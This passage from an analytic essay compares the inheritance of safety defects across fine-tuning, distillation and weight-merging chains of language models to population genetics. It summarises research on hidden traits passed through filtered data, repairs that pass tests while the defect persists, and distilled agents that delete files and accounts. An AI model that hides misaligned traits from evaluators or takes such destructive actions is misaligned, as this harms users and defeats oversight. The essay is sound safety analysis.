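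The decline may have a limit. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuned models tend to revert to the behaviour they had after pre-training, before alignment. If this reversion causes the losses, a long chain would end up about as unsafe as its pretrained ancestor and then stop getting worse, but five steps are too few to tell whether this happens.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found a less regular pattern. They trained two models on three tasks (programming, summarising German text and answering science questions) in all six possible orders. After each step they counted how many of 240 harmful requests the model answered. The table gives the percentages for Llama 3, which began at 5.8%.

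| Order of tasks | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, summaries, science | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Programming, science, summaries | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| Summaries, programming, science | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Summaries, science, programming | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Science, summaries, programming | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Science, programming, summaries | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |

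The other model, Mistral 7B, was less safe to begin with. It answered 52.1% of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning and 68.7% on average after three fine-tunes. On both models, the first fine-tune always raised the share of harmful requests answered. Of the 24 later fine-tunes, 14 raised it, eight lowered it and two left it unchanged. No chain returned to its starting level.

Fine-tuning on programming made both models less safe when it came first, but safer in all four chains where it came last. In one Mistral chain, it lowered the share from 72.9% to 57.9%. Fine-tuning on science questions did more harm when it came last. On Llama, it raised the share to 10.4% when it came first, whereas chains that ended with it finished at 47.7% on average. The effect of a fine-tune therefore depends on the training that came before it. Haigh's model does not allow for this, because each mutation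 in it reduces fitness by the same factor in any genome.

The amount of training may matter as much as the number of generations. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split 5,000 programming examples into three parts and trained on them one after another. Llama ended at about 29%, close to the 30.4% it reached after a single fine-tune on 5,000 examples. Mistral ended at about 70%, compared with 59.2% after the single fine-tune. Each figure comes from one run, so the difference between the models could be chance.

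Both studies kept every child, good or bad, and trained it again. So, like the virus experiments, they measured how defects arise with little or no selection against them.

### Repair as reverse mutation

Muller's ratchet depends on reverse mutations being too rare to matter. In the chains that ended with programming, fine-tuning undid some damage even though nobody intended it to, and developers can also fine-tune specifically to repair damage. If they kept an earlier checkpoint, they can return to it, but they lose the training done since then.

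Preventing the loss is easier than repairing it. Alssum and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the 5,000 mathematics problems and trained the model to keep giving the same outputs on those examples. The model then answered 0.5% of harmful requests instead of 66.0%, and scored 22.0% on mathematics instead of 24.8%.

The effect of safety examples depends heavily on the responses they teach. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral in two ways with the same 500 examples. When they trained the model to match the original's outputs, it answered 46.7% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than the original's 52.1%. This method preserves an ancestor's defects along with its good traits. When they trained the model on correct responses instead, it answered only 1.0% of harmful requests, but it refused 66.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 13.0%.

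Guo and colleagues steered each fine-tune away from the weight changes that most affect safety, then tested the model and briefly retrained it if its safety had dropped too far. After five fine-tunes the safety score was 81.6, compared with 24.9 without these protections. The protected model's score still fell by about two points per fine-tune. The brief retraining recovered 2.7 points in 200 steps, and another 200 steps added only 0.2.

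Value defects can also be repaired after they appear. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, started from a version of Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, that someone had modified to remove its refusals. They gave an OpenAI model 12 hours to restore the Gemma model's safety. The OpenAI model repeatedly wrote example conversations, trained a new adapter on them and measured the result. The version it chose was trained on 1,098 different conversations.

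In the final test, which used questions held back until the end, another AI model graded each answer three times. It found harmful help in 470 of its 663 judgments on the stripped model's answers to harmful requests, compared with one for the repaired model and 26 for Google's own release. The repair therefore went further than restoring the original behaviour. The repaired model also refused harmless requests more often, in 25 of 348 judgments compared with eight for Google's release, which exceeded a limit the researchers had set in advance. In genetic terms, the repair resembles a compensatory mutation more than a true reversal.

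The stripped Gemma shows that lost refusals can be restored, at least when someone knows what is missing. Skye and Eam did not measure sycophancy. Their final questions also came from the same two public collections as the OpenAI model's practice questions, so the result may be weaker on unfamiliar requests.

### Whether repair removes a defect or hides it

A model can pass its tests after a repair and still carry the defect. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some treatments for emergent misalignment left models that behaved well in standard evaluations but became misaligned again when a prompt contained certain cues. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a similar problem with inoculation prompting, which adds instructions requesting the bad behaviour to the training data so that the model learns to show it only when asked. In one study this reduced misalignment from about 20% to 3%,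 but suitable prompts could bring much of it back.

Early stopping can have the same weakness. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke misalignment, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its control, which was trained on secure code. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B had looked safe on neutral prompts, but on these it behaved like the fully trained version, so it already had some of the defect.

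Evidence from inside the models also suggests that training can produce refusals without preserving the original mechanism. Earlier research had found a pattern in a model's internal activity, called a direction, that helps produce refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed this pattern from Llama after its three fine-tunes. If the model had also been trained to match the original's outputs during those fine-tunes, it lost 71% of its refusals, about as many as the original model did. If it had been trained on correct responses instead, it lost only 6%, so its refusals evidently no longer relied on that pattern. The experiment doesn't show whether this makes them sturdier or makes them fail in situations that the original mechanism handled.

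A repair that only hides a defect can be worse for a lineage than no repair. Developers may reject a model that openly helps with dangerous requests, so selection against that defect is strong (s is high). Once a repair conceals the defect, the model passes the same tests as a sound one, so s falls to almost zero and other developers build on the model.

*SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for finding and repairing safety losses, lists as an open question whether repairs survive repeated fine-tuning. One could test this by fine-tuning a repaired model and an undamaged one on the same harmless data and comparing how quickly each stops refusing harmful requests.

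## How distillation chains pass on or lose traits

A fine-tuned child starts with all of its parent's weights, whereas a distilled student receives only a finite set of its teacher's outputs. That set may by chance leave out something the teacher does rarely, so a chain of students can lose good behaviour. The chain can also pick up bad behaviour, because the outputs may carry traits that nobody reading them would notice.

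### How finite samples lose rare behaviour

In Gilestro's inheritance model, each child is based on n outputs drawn at random from its parent. The child produces each item of knowledge as often as it appears in those draws. If 3 of 200 draws are the same item, the child produces it 1.5% of the time, whatever its frequency in the parent. The child loses any item that appears in none of the 200 draws.

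This procedure is identical to the Wright–Fisher model, the standard description of genetic drift, in which each generation is a random sample of the last. Here the individuals are training examples, whereas Haigh's N counts organisms or, by analogy, models. A lineage with only one model per generation can therefore still undergo drift.

Gilestro measures diversity, H, as the chance that two random outputs are different items. Two outputs of the child trace back to the same training example with probability 1/n, and then they are identical. Otherwise they differ as often as two outputs of the parent would. Each generation therefore keeps a share 1 − 1/n of the diversity on average, and after t generations the expected diversity is

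H_t = H₀ × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 200 examples per generation, 0.995^100, or about 61%, of the original diversity remains after 100 generations. With 2,000 examples, 95% would remain.

Rare items disappear much faster than overall diversity declines. A sample of 200 outputs will probably miss an item that appears once in a thousand, so the lineage can lose that item in one generation, while overall diversity falls by only about half a per cent.

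*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the long-run odds that a word or phrase survives when language models repeatedly regenerate text. An item that holds k of M places eventually disappears with probability 1 − k/M. Replacing only part of the text in each round delays the loss but doesn't change the odds. An item that starts at 1% therefore vanishes in 99 lineages out of 100 and displaces everything else in the remaining one.

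Training on model output can degrade a model, an effect researchers call model collapse after *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). Real networks don't copy frequencies exactly, so they collapse faster or more slowly than drift predicts. Gilestro found that two kinds of sequence-generating network spread some probability onto items absent from their training data. This slowed their collapse, but spurious items also persisted. An image-generating network did the opposite and favoured its most common outputs. It began with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), and after fifteen generations without real data it drew only one kind. Adding a single adjustable term to the copying step reproduced either departure from drift.

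In the inheritance model, losses become permanent when a population replaces its reference, the original distribution of real data, with its own collapsed output. After that, no real data restores the lost items. A developer might make losses permanent in a similar way by discarding the original data and judging new data by the current model's answers.

The loss is permanent, as it is in Muller's ratchet. But unlike the ratchet, Gilestro's model adds no new harmful changes, and chance is as likely to remove a rare bad habit as a rare good one. Drift threatens values mainly because models rarely need to show some of the behaviour that developers care about most, such as refusing to help make a nerve agent.

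### Real data as immigration

Immigrants can restore genetic variety to a small animal population, and real data can do the same for a lineage of models. Suppose a developer adds m verified real examples to the n inherited ones in every generation. Gilestro shows that diversity then settles at a fixed share of the diversity in the real data:

share kept = m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

When real examples are a small minority, the share of diversity kept is about 2m/(2m + 1), where m is the number of real examples per generation. One real example per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity, and ten keep 95%.

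The size of the inherited sample drops out of the formula because it affects drift and immigration equally. When we trace two of the child's outputs back through training sets of N examples, the chance at each generation that both come from the same example is about 1/N, and the chance that one of them comes from one of the m real examples is about 2m/N. N cancels, so the odds are 2m to 1 that a real example turns up first. Ten real examples therefore keep 95% of the diversity whether the training set holds 200 examples or two million. Conservation biologists use a similar rule of thumb, one migrant per generation.

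Harmful data seem to follow the same rule. Gilestro cites an experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest trained on twenty times as much data as the smallest.

Keeping a particular rare item takes far more real data than keeping overall diversity. An item with frequency p appears at least once among m real examples with probability

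1 − e^(−mp)

If an item makes up a fraction p of the real data, a sample of 1/p real examples has about a 63% chance of including it. An item that occurs once in 10,000 real examples therefore needs at least about 10,000 real examples in every generation. Even then, the child model can lose a single copy when it learns from a sample of the combined data. Ten real examples keep 95% of the diversity but have only a 0.1% chance of including the item.

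Suppose one real conversation in 10,000 contains a request for help with a poison, followed by a refusal. A developer who adds a few hundred random conversations per generation would probably add none of these refusals, and a general measure of diversity would not reveal the gap. Choosing the examples works better than sampling at random. In one of Gilestro's simulations, real data aimed at one topic out of ten kept about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over all ten kept 7%. This fits the fine-tuning experiment in which 250 chosen safety examples preserved nearly all of a model's refusals.

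The rule may overstate the danger because it treats every item as separate. A student trained on refusals of other dangerous requests may also refuse one about poison, even if its training data included no such example. Researchers would have to measure how far each value generalises in this way.

### Changes that sampling does not explain

Distillation between real models can change values in several directions at once. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some of the reasoning models had been distilled from a stronger one. With neutral instructions, these gave stereotyped responses to 10.5% of prompts, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary models, and refused 32.0% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5%. However, they leaked personal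 data less often, and their toxicity scores were only slightly higher, at 20.3% compared with 17.7%.

Random omission of rare examples probably didn't cause such large increases in both stereotyping and refusal. The students may have copied their teachers' faults, or training on reasoning may have caused new ones. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Subliminal learning

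A student can also acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). They gave a teacher a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Broad misalignment could also pass through numbers this way.

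The transfer usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model or closely matched ones. Intuitively, training a teacher to favor owls changes its weights, which also slightly alters the numbers it generates. If a student starts from the same weights, learning to generate those numbers tends to move its weights in a similar direction. In an unrelated network, the changes that reproduce the numbers need not produce a preference for owls.

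A theorem by Cloud and colleagues supports this picture. It states that if a student and teacher have the same starting point, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the data (described in Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*). Researchers still disagree about the details of the mechanism. Vo and colleagues also cite a study in which the effect disappeared when training changed all of the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, so it may be weaker in full-scale training.

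In the invented family, Pupil has a different design from its teacher, Medic-2, so it would be unlikely to pick up a hidden trait through unrelated data. It could still learn to flatter patients, because Medic-2's replies openly flatter them.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested more realistic data than number sequences. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on other subjects. Another model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. When the teacher loved dolphins, students trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. The increase was 11 points for eagles, about 2 to 3 points for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls. Even when the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the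 students' preference for dolphins rose by 18 points. A filter that checks only a text's meaning would therefore have missed the transfer.

Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, can pass on a more dangerous habit. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for tasks that required no deletion, and the researchers removed any that mentioned anything destructive. When a task left the choice open, students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

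Part of this increase came from the format of the training data. A control teacher learned the same tasks with reversible actions in place of deletion, and its students still chose destruction first in 6.9% of trials. In a more realistic test, agents could look around before acting, and their actions took effect. The biased teacher's students destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control students and 6.4% for the original model. Results also varied widely by random seed. In the simpler test, the biased teacher's three students chose destruction first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials.

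Dang and colleagues also trained three students from a different model family, Qwen, on a Llama teacher's plans. Destructive first choices rose by 9.3 points on average, but one student fell below its baseline. In the Llama family, destructive first choices had risen by 15.2 points even among students whose teacher was trained on random harmless tasks. The Qwen result is therefore weak evidence that the bias can pass between unrelated models.

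Hidden traits can pass to a student that never sees the teacher's text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only supplies the probability that it would have chosen each word. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with teachers that gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time. On-policy distillation on general prompts raised the students' rate from 6.7%, the rate of the Llama model they started from, to 67.2%, compared with 57.6% for students trained to copy the teacher's filtered answers. On mathematics problems, on-policy distillation raised the rate only to 24.5%, despite more than six times as many examples per pass through the data.

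Distillation can also reduce misalignment. When Askin and colleagues distilled an aligned teacher into a misaligned student, the student's misalignment fell almost to the original model's level. They suggest that extensive earlier safety training may make models easier to realign than to misalign.

A model used only as a judge can also pass on a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports transfer when the student trains on its own outputs and receives only scores from the judge. The traits need not be simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned an arbitrary numerical rule from 50,000 examples. A student then partly learned the rule from the teacher's predictions, even though the researchers had removed digits and task-related words. The rule accounted for 38% of the variation in the student's answers, compared with 92% for the teacher.

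Distillation can also copy traits inexactly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student may acquire a trait related to its teacher's instead of the same one. A test designed around a teacher's known defect could therefore miss the related defect in its student.

### What happens over several generations

All of these experiments involve a single generation, and the students usually acquired less of the trait than their teachers had. In the experiment by Askin and colleagues, students that copied answers to general prompts acquired about 66% of the teacher's excess misalignment. If every later generation also kept 66% of the previous one's, less than 2% of the original would remain after ten generations. If the later losses were smaller, the trait could last much longer, so results from one generation don't reliably predict what happens over a chain.

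In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) followed chains in which the training data openly showed the trait. They tested seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment and a mystical, effusive tone. Each new model started from the original weights and trained on its predecessor's output. The traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough data, the mystical tone lasted at least 20 generations without growing stronger. In chains that trained on free-form documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials.

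Traits could instead grow until they reached an extreme when each model kept its predecessor's weights and was trained to prefer the latest model's answers over the original model's. Roe and colleagues used this setup to imitate a company that keeps updating a product whose users prefer the newest version. The growth mostly disappeared when every generation restarted from the original weights. Strong growth often made the writing worse, and one model trained towards superstitious optimism ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

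### Ten generations of a hidden preference

In September 2026, Vo and colleagues reported an experiment that followed a subliminal trait through ten generations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that praised owls. Each copy founded a lineage and wrote 30,000 continuations of random number sequences. The researchers kept only continuations made of digits, spaces and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each student then wrote numbers to train the next, so only the founder of each lineage trained on text about owls.

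To measure the trait, the researchers asked each model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. They also measured how far each model's internal activity had moved from the original model's in the direction typical of owl-loving teachers. To keep this measure independent, they derived the direction for each lineage from the teachers of the other two.

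| Measure, averaged over three lineages | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls, usual system prompt | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Answers that mention owls, system prompt removed | 80% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Internal shift relative to the teacher, usual system prompt | 100% | 75% | 57.5% |

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Most of the decline in owl mentions came in the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, the rate of owl mentions fell by an average of about 10% of its previous value per generation, and more slowly in later generations. The internal shift lost 4.5% per generation up to the fifth and 1.5% per generation after that. If the same curve continued, 45% of the teacher's shift would remain after 100 generations. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference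 would eventually vanish or level off.

All the students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. When the researchers removed it, none of the 180 answers from the tenth generation mentioned owls, but the internal shift was still present on every question, at 26% to 29% of the teachers' level. A developer who tested these students without that prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

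The internal measure alone doesn't prove that a preference for owls remained, because with the usual system prompt it also gave positive readings in a lineage that had failed to pass the trait on. Vo and colleagues therefore took the average difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation student and the original model, and added it to the original model's activity while that model wrote. Without any system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. The same procedure had no effect with students from the failed lineage or from one whose founder had no trait. So the tenth-generation students still carried something that could produce the behaviour, although they didn't show it themselves.

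The lineage that failed lost its trait to a bottleneck. Eight teachers trained by the same recipe all mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The teacher with the lowest share left its student only 444 examples. When the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to that size, its students mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers instead of 36.7% on the same questions.

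The rates of decay may not apply to other chains. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three founding teachers because much of their output passed the filter. The experiment also tested only one harmless preference in one fairly small model, trained with LoRA adapters.

### Ratchet or decay

The owl chain looks like decay. Each generation had less of the trait than the founder, and no new traits accumulated. Restarting each student from the original weights helps explain this, because the student inherits only the changes to its teacher that it can relearn from the data. In a ratchet, a lineage would keep its old defects while adding new ones.

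Even with decay, a lineage can end up with many defects if every generation adds some. If each generation introduces one new defect and passes on 90% of those it received, the average number levels off at ten, as in the earlier example of selection against defects. That limit depends on the loss staying at 10% per generation. If the loss keeps shrinking, as it did for the internal shift in the owl experiment, the total can keep rising without limit. No one has yet run an experiment that adds a new trait in each generation to see which happens.

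In experiments by Roe and colleagues on chains that keep their weights and train repeatedly on preferences, one existing trait grew stronger, whereas Muller's ratchet accumulates many separate mutations. Changes are not clearly irreversible in either these chains or teacher-student chains, since an aligned teacher can undo misalignment that a student has acquired. The loss of rare behaviour is closer to a ratchet, because a student cannot relearn a behaviour from its teacher's output once that behaviour no longer appears there.

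A trait that a model no longer expresses also escapes selection, just as a defect does when a repair hides it. No one knows whether the model can still pass on such a trait. Vo and colleagues propose testing this by continuing a chain after its models stop mentioning owls.

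## How averaging weights differs from sexual recombination

A merged model has a second parent, from which it could recover what the first has lost. Sexual recombination does this by giving each child a different mixture of its parents' genes, whereas averaging produces a single mixture that contains part of every change in both parents.

### Eight defects in two parents

Suppose two parents carry four defects each, at eight different places in the genome. At each place, one parent has a defective gene and the other a sound one, and the child inherits either with probability one half. The child therefore carries 8 × ½ = 4 defects on average, as many as each parent, so recombination alone does not lower the average.

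What it does is make the children differ. There are 2^8 = 256 equally likely combinations, of which one has no defects and eight have exactly one. A child therefore carries at most one defect with probability 9/256, or about 3.5%. Among twenty children, the chance that at least one is that clean is

1 − (247/256)^20 ≈ 51%

and the chance that at least one carries two or fewer is 96%. Others are unlucky and carry six, seven or eight. If selection keeps the cleanest children, the next generation starts with fewer defects than either parent had.

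Now suppose the parents are models fine-tuned from one base, and a developer averages their weights. Each defect comes from a change that only one parent has, so averaging halves that change, and the merged model carries all eight defects at half strength. Repeating the merge gives the same model, so twenty merges would produce no variation for selection to act on.

Whether the merged model is better than its parents depends on how much harm a half-strength defect does. If a full-strength defect does one unit of harm, each parent's total harm is 4, and the merged model's could be almost anything from 0 to 8.

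| How harm depends on strength | Harm per defect at half strength | Total for the merged model |
|---|---|---|
| No harm until well above half strength | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional to the square of strength | 0.25 | 2 |
| Proportional to strength | 0.5 | 4 |
| Almost full harm at half strength | 0.9 | 7.2 |

In the first case, averaging removes every defect at once without selection, a result that would be unlikely among twenty sexually produced children. In the last case, averaging nearly doubles the harm. We can only tell which row describes a given value defect by measuring.

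A network's outputs can't safely be assumed to change in proportion to changes in its weights. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested this assumption by replacing image-recognition models with approximations for which it holds exactly. Combining several skills worked significantly less well in the approximations than in the real networks, so the real networks must rely partly on non-proportional responses.

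Neither averaging nor recombination helps with a defect that both parents share.

### Blending inheritance

Before biologists accepted Mendel's work, many thought that offspring were an average of their parents, which is called blending inheritance. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin used this idea to object to Darwin. He argued that if a single animal had a useful new trait, its offspring with an ordinary mate would have half the trait, its grandchildren a quarter, and its descendants after ten generations less than a thousandth, so selection could never establish it. Mendel's discovery that genes are inherited whole or not at all answered the objection. Gilestro, who applies Jenkin's argument to AI models, adds that later researchers found a flaw in it even under blending, because the same trait can keep arising by new mutation.

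Dilution affects harmful traits as much as useful ones. If a developer averages ten siblings and only one of them flatters its users, the change behind the flattery shrinks to a tenth of its size. The same happens to a useful change found in only one sibling, such as having learned to refuse requests for help with poisons. Averaging preserves whatever most of the parents have in common, whether good or bad.

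Blending also reduces the variation that selection needs. If unrelated parents pair at random and each child is their exact average, the variance of a trait halves every generation, leaving 3% after five generations. Inheriting genes whole preserves this variation, because a gene that one child lacks is still intact in another.

Gilestro makes the argument precise for models that learn from other models' outputs. A child trains on n outputs, drawn either from one parent chosen at random or from the pooled outputs of all N parents. If only one parent holds a rare item, pooling makes the item N times more likely to be available to the child but also N times less frequent. The two effects cancel, so pooling doesn't make the item more likely to survive.

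For example, suppose that one of ten parents shows a behaviour in one output per thousand, and the child trains on 100 outputs. The behaviour has a 0.95% chance of appearing in the child's training data if all the outputs come from one randomly chosen parent, and practically the same chance, 1.00%, if they are drawn from a pool of all ten parents' outputs.

The equality holds only for items so rare that the child would seldom receive more than one example. If the parent showed the behaviour in one output out of twenty, the chances would be 9.9% with a single random parent and 39% with pooling. Pooling is then safer because a single random parent would supply more examples than the child needs if it had the behaviour, and none if it were one of the other nine.

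The proposition concerns averaged outputs and applies to averaged weights only by analogy. Gilestro also describes an alternative, union, in which the child takes each item at the frequency it has in the parent that shows it most. Each additional parent makes a rare item more likely to survive. But union requires a way to judge which parent to copy, and unless that method can recognise bad behaviour, the child would also inherit each parent's worst behaviours at full strength.

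### Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

Developers have many alternatives to the plain average. The simplest is task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced. It adds up the parents' task vectors, multiplies the sum by a chosen scale λ and adds the result to the base model:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (task vector of A + task vector of B)

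With two parents, λ = ½ gives the plain average, while λ = 1 adds each parent's changes in full. When Ilharco and colleagues merged pairs of specialist image-recognition models, choosing λ by testing, the merged models kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. A merge of all eight specialists kept 91.2%.

Task vectors can also be subtracted, which has no counterpart in sexual reproduction. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting a scaled version of that task vector from the original model lowered the share from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. A random change of the same size had no effect. A developer can therefore weaken a defect without a second parent model that lacks it, but has to know about the defect and be able to train a model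 that displays it.

TIES, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, tries to prevent parents from diluting or cancelling each other's changes. It has three steps:

1. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and reset the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes to decide whether the merged model should raise or lower it.
3. Average only the changes that go in the chosen direction, leaving out the zeros.

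Suppose parent A raised a weight by 6 units and parent B left it unchanged. The plain average raises it by 3, but TIES raises it by 6. If B had instead lowered the weight by 2, the average would raise it by 2 and TIES still by 6. The child can therefore inherit a weight's value intact from one parent, as it would a gene. But TIES selects changes by size, not by chance or merit, so the same parents always produce the same child, and a large harmful change overrides a small useful one.

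DARE is closer to a lottery because it randomly deletes most of each parent's changes, often 90%, and multiplies the rest to compensate (by ten when 90% are deleted). In *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), Yu, Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could lose 90% or even 99% of their changes this way with little effect on performance. Without the multiplication, deleting 30% or 40% did noticeable damage. The method also failed on models that had gone through further pre-training, whose changes were more than ten times larger.

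The deletions are random, but the child's behaviour varies little from one random draw to the next. If a behaviour depends equally on 10,000 changed weights, about 1,000 of the changes survive at ten times their original size, and their combined effect typically varies by only about 3%. A defect would be either fully inherited or lost only if it depended on very few weights. Developers usually follow DARE with task arithmetic or TIES, so the child still inherits part of every defect in both parents.

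In their own tests, Yadav and colleagues found that TIES clearly outperformed plain averaging. With the language model T5-large, the merged model scored 74.4 with TIES and 59.6 with plain averaging, while the separate specialists scored 88.8. In later comparisons on newer language models, simpler methods did better. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with siblings specialised in mathematics or programming. The merged models mostly scored between their two parents, as blending predicts, but those made with TIES, or with DARE followed by TIES, often scored below both. *Souper-Model* (2025) reports that plain averages of carefully chosen models also outperformed these two methods, which caused severe losses in tool use.

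Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged public models not designed for merging. They took 12 fine-tuned versions of each of four base models and tested the merges on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably produced models better than all of their parents, and the gains were generally below one percentage point. TIES stayed close to the base model's performance, partly because Hitit and colleagues applied only a tenth of its merged weight change, while they applied all of task arithmetic's.

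### Breeding many merges and keeping the best

Averaging can produce different children if the developer varies the parents' shares. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) draws these shares at random for each merge, so one child might be 70% A and 30% B, and the next the reverse. But within each child, all of A's changes are still scaled by the same share. If each parent has four equally harmful defects and harm is proportional to strength, the total harm is 4 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 4. Changing the shares changes which defects are stronger, but the total is still 4.

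A method can produce children with fewer defects only if it treats different parts of the network differently. Sakana AI's method picks a random split point in the list of weights and uses one mixing ratio before it and the opposite ratio after it. At the most extreme ratio, the child takes all the weights before the point from one parent and all those after it from the other, much as chromosomes exchange segments. If A's defects all lay before the point and B's all after it, one such child would have none of the eight defects, and the child made from the remaining segments would have all of them. At less extreme ratios, the method still blends the parents' weights on both sides of the point.

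Sakana AI's experiments also showed how crossover uses up variation. In a population of small networks that started from random weights, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm improved faster at first with crossover than without it, but then settled on a worse solution because the networks had become too similar. Sakana AI's own method counters this by rewarding models that solve problems few others can, and by favoring second parents that do well where the first does badly.

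In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) used a search algorithm to choose the mixing ratios for each layer. They compare this kind of merging to blending colours. A second version of their method sends data through unaltered layers from different models in a new order, so each layer is inherited whole. If each of the eight defects lay in a separate layer, a search over layers could in principle leave them all out. But behaviours often depend on many layers, so defects would rarely separate this cleanly.

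*Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for evolutionary merging in which the "genotype" is the list of mixing ratios and other settings, not the weights. The program starts with random lists, builds and tests a merged model from each, keeps the best lists, and recombines and mutates them to make the next set. One search combined models specialised in Italian, English, German and Dutch. The merged model answered between 69% and 79% of science questions correctly, depending on the language, and beat the specialist in every language, by 19 percentage points in Dutch.

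Some methods return the merged models to the population. In *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026), models pair up at random, each pair produces one child, and the child replaces an existing model only if it scores higher. Gilestro also tested screening on language models. On hard tasks, choosing the best of many randomly weighted merges beat a merge with ratios fixed in advance in every run. In one run the fixed merge failed badly, and screening avoided the failure.

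Screening merged models restores the selection that a single average lacks. A developer can also produce and test far more merges than most animals have offspring. But screening removes a defect only if the defect lowers the score, and all of these searches scored the models on skills.

### Routing between intact models

Routing keeps the parent models separate and sends each request to the most suitable one. Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, treat it as the extreme case of a merge whose mixing ratios change with the input. They combined ten adapters for a model with 2.8 billion weights and tested the combinations on 256 tasks. Routing made fewer errors than any merge with fixed ratios. Averaging the models' outputs also beat merging, but required running all ten for every request.

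Routing sends each request to an existing model, so it doesn't create a child with a new combination of traits. In the invented family, a router would send medical questions to Medic-2, which would still flatter patients, and programming questions to Coder, which would still lie about its tests. Each defect stays at full strength but affects only the requests sent to the model that has it.

The next table shows the result of applying the methods to the eight defects under three assumptions: a defect's harm is proportional to its strength, each defect depends on many weights that changed in only one parent, and those changes are large enough for TIES to keep.

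| Method | Defects that remain | Total harm | Do repeated merges differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual recombination | each one whole or absent | 0 to 8, average 4 | yes |
| Plain average | all eight at half strength | 4 | no |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | all eight at 40% strength | 3.2 | no |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | all eight at full strength | 8 | no |
| TIES, λ = 1 | all eight at full strength | 8 | no |
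| DARE, then plain average | all eight near half strength | about 4 | slightly |
| Randomly weighted average | one parent's stronger, the other's weaker | 4 | yes, but not in total harm |
| Random split point | depends on where the defects lie | 0 to 8 | yes |
| Routing | four at full strength for any request | 4 | no |

TIES prevents dilution of a specialist model's changes, and the same mechanism preserves the model's defects. Researchers have used both values of λ for task arithmetic, and the harm is more than twice as large with one as with the other.

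### The Fisher–Muller effect

Recombination can also bring useful traits together. In an asexual population, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals can't combine in one descendant. The two lineages compete, and usually one dies out, along with its mutation. In a sexual population, a child can inherit both. Ronald Fisher described this advantage in 1930 and Muller in 1932, so biologists call it the Fisher–Muller effect.

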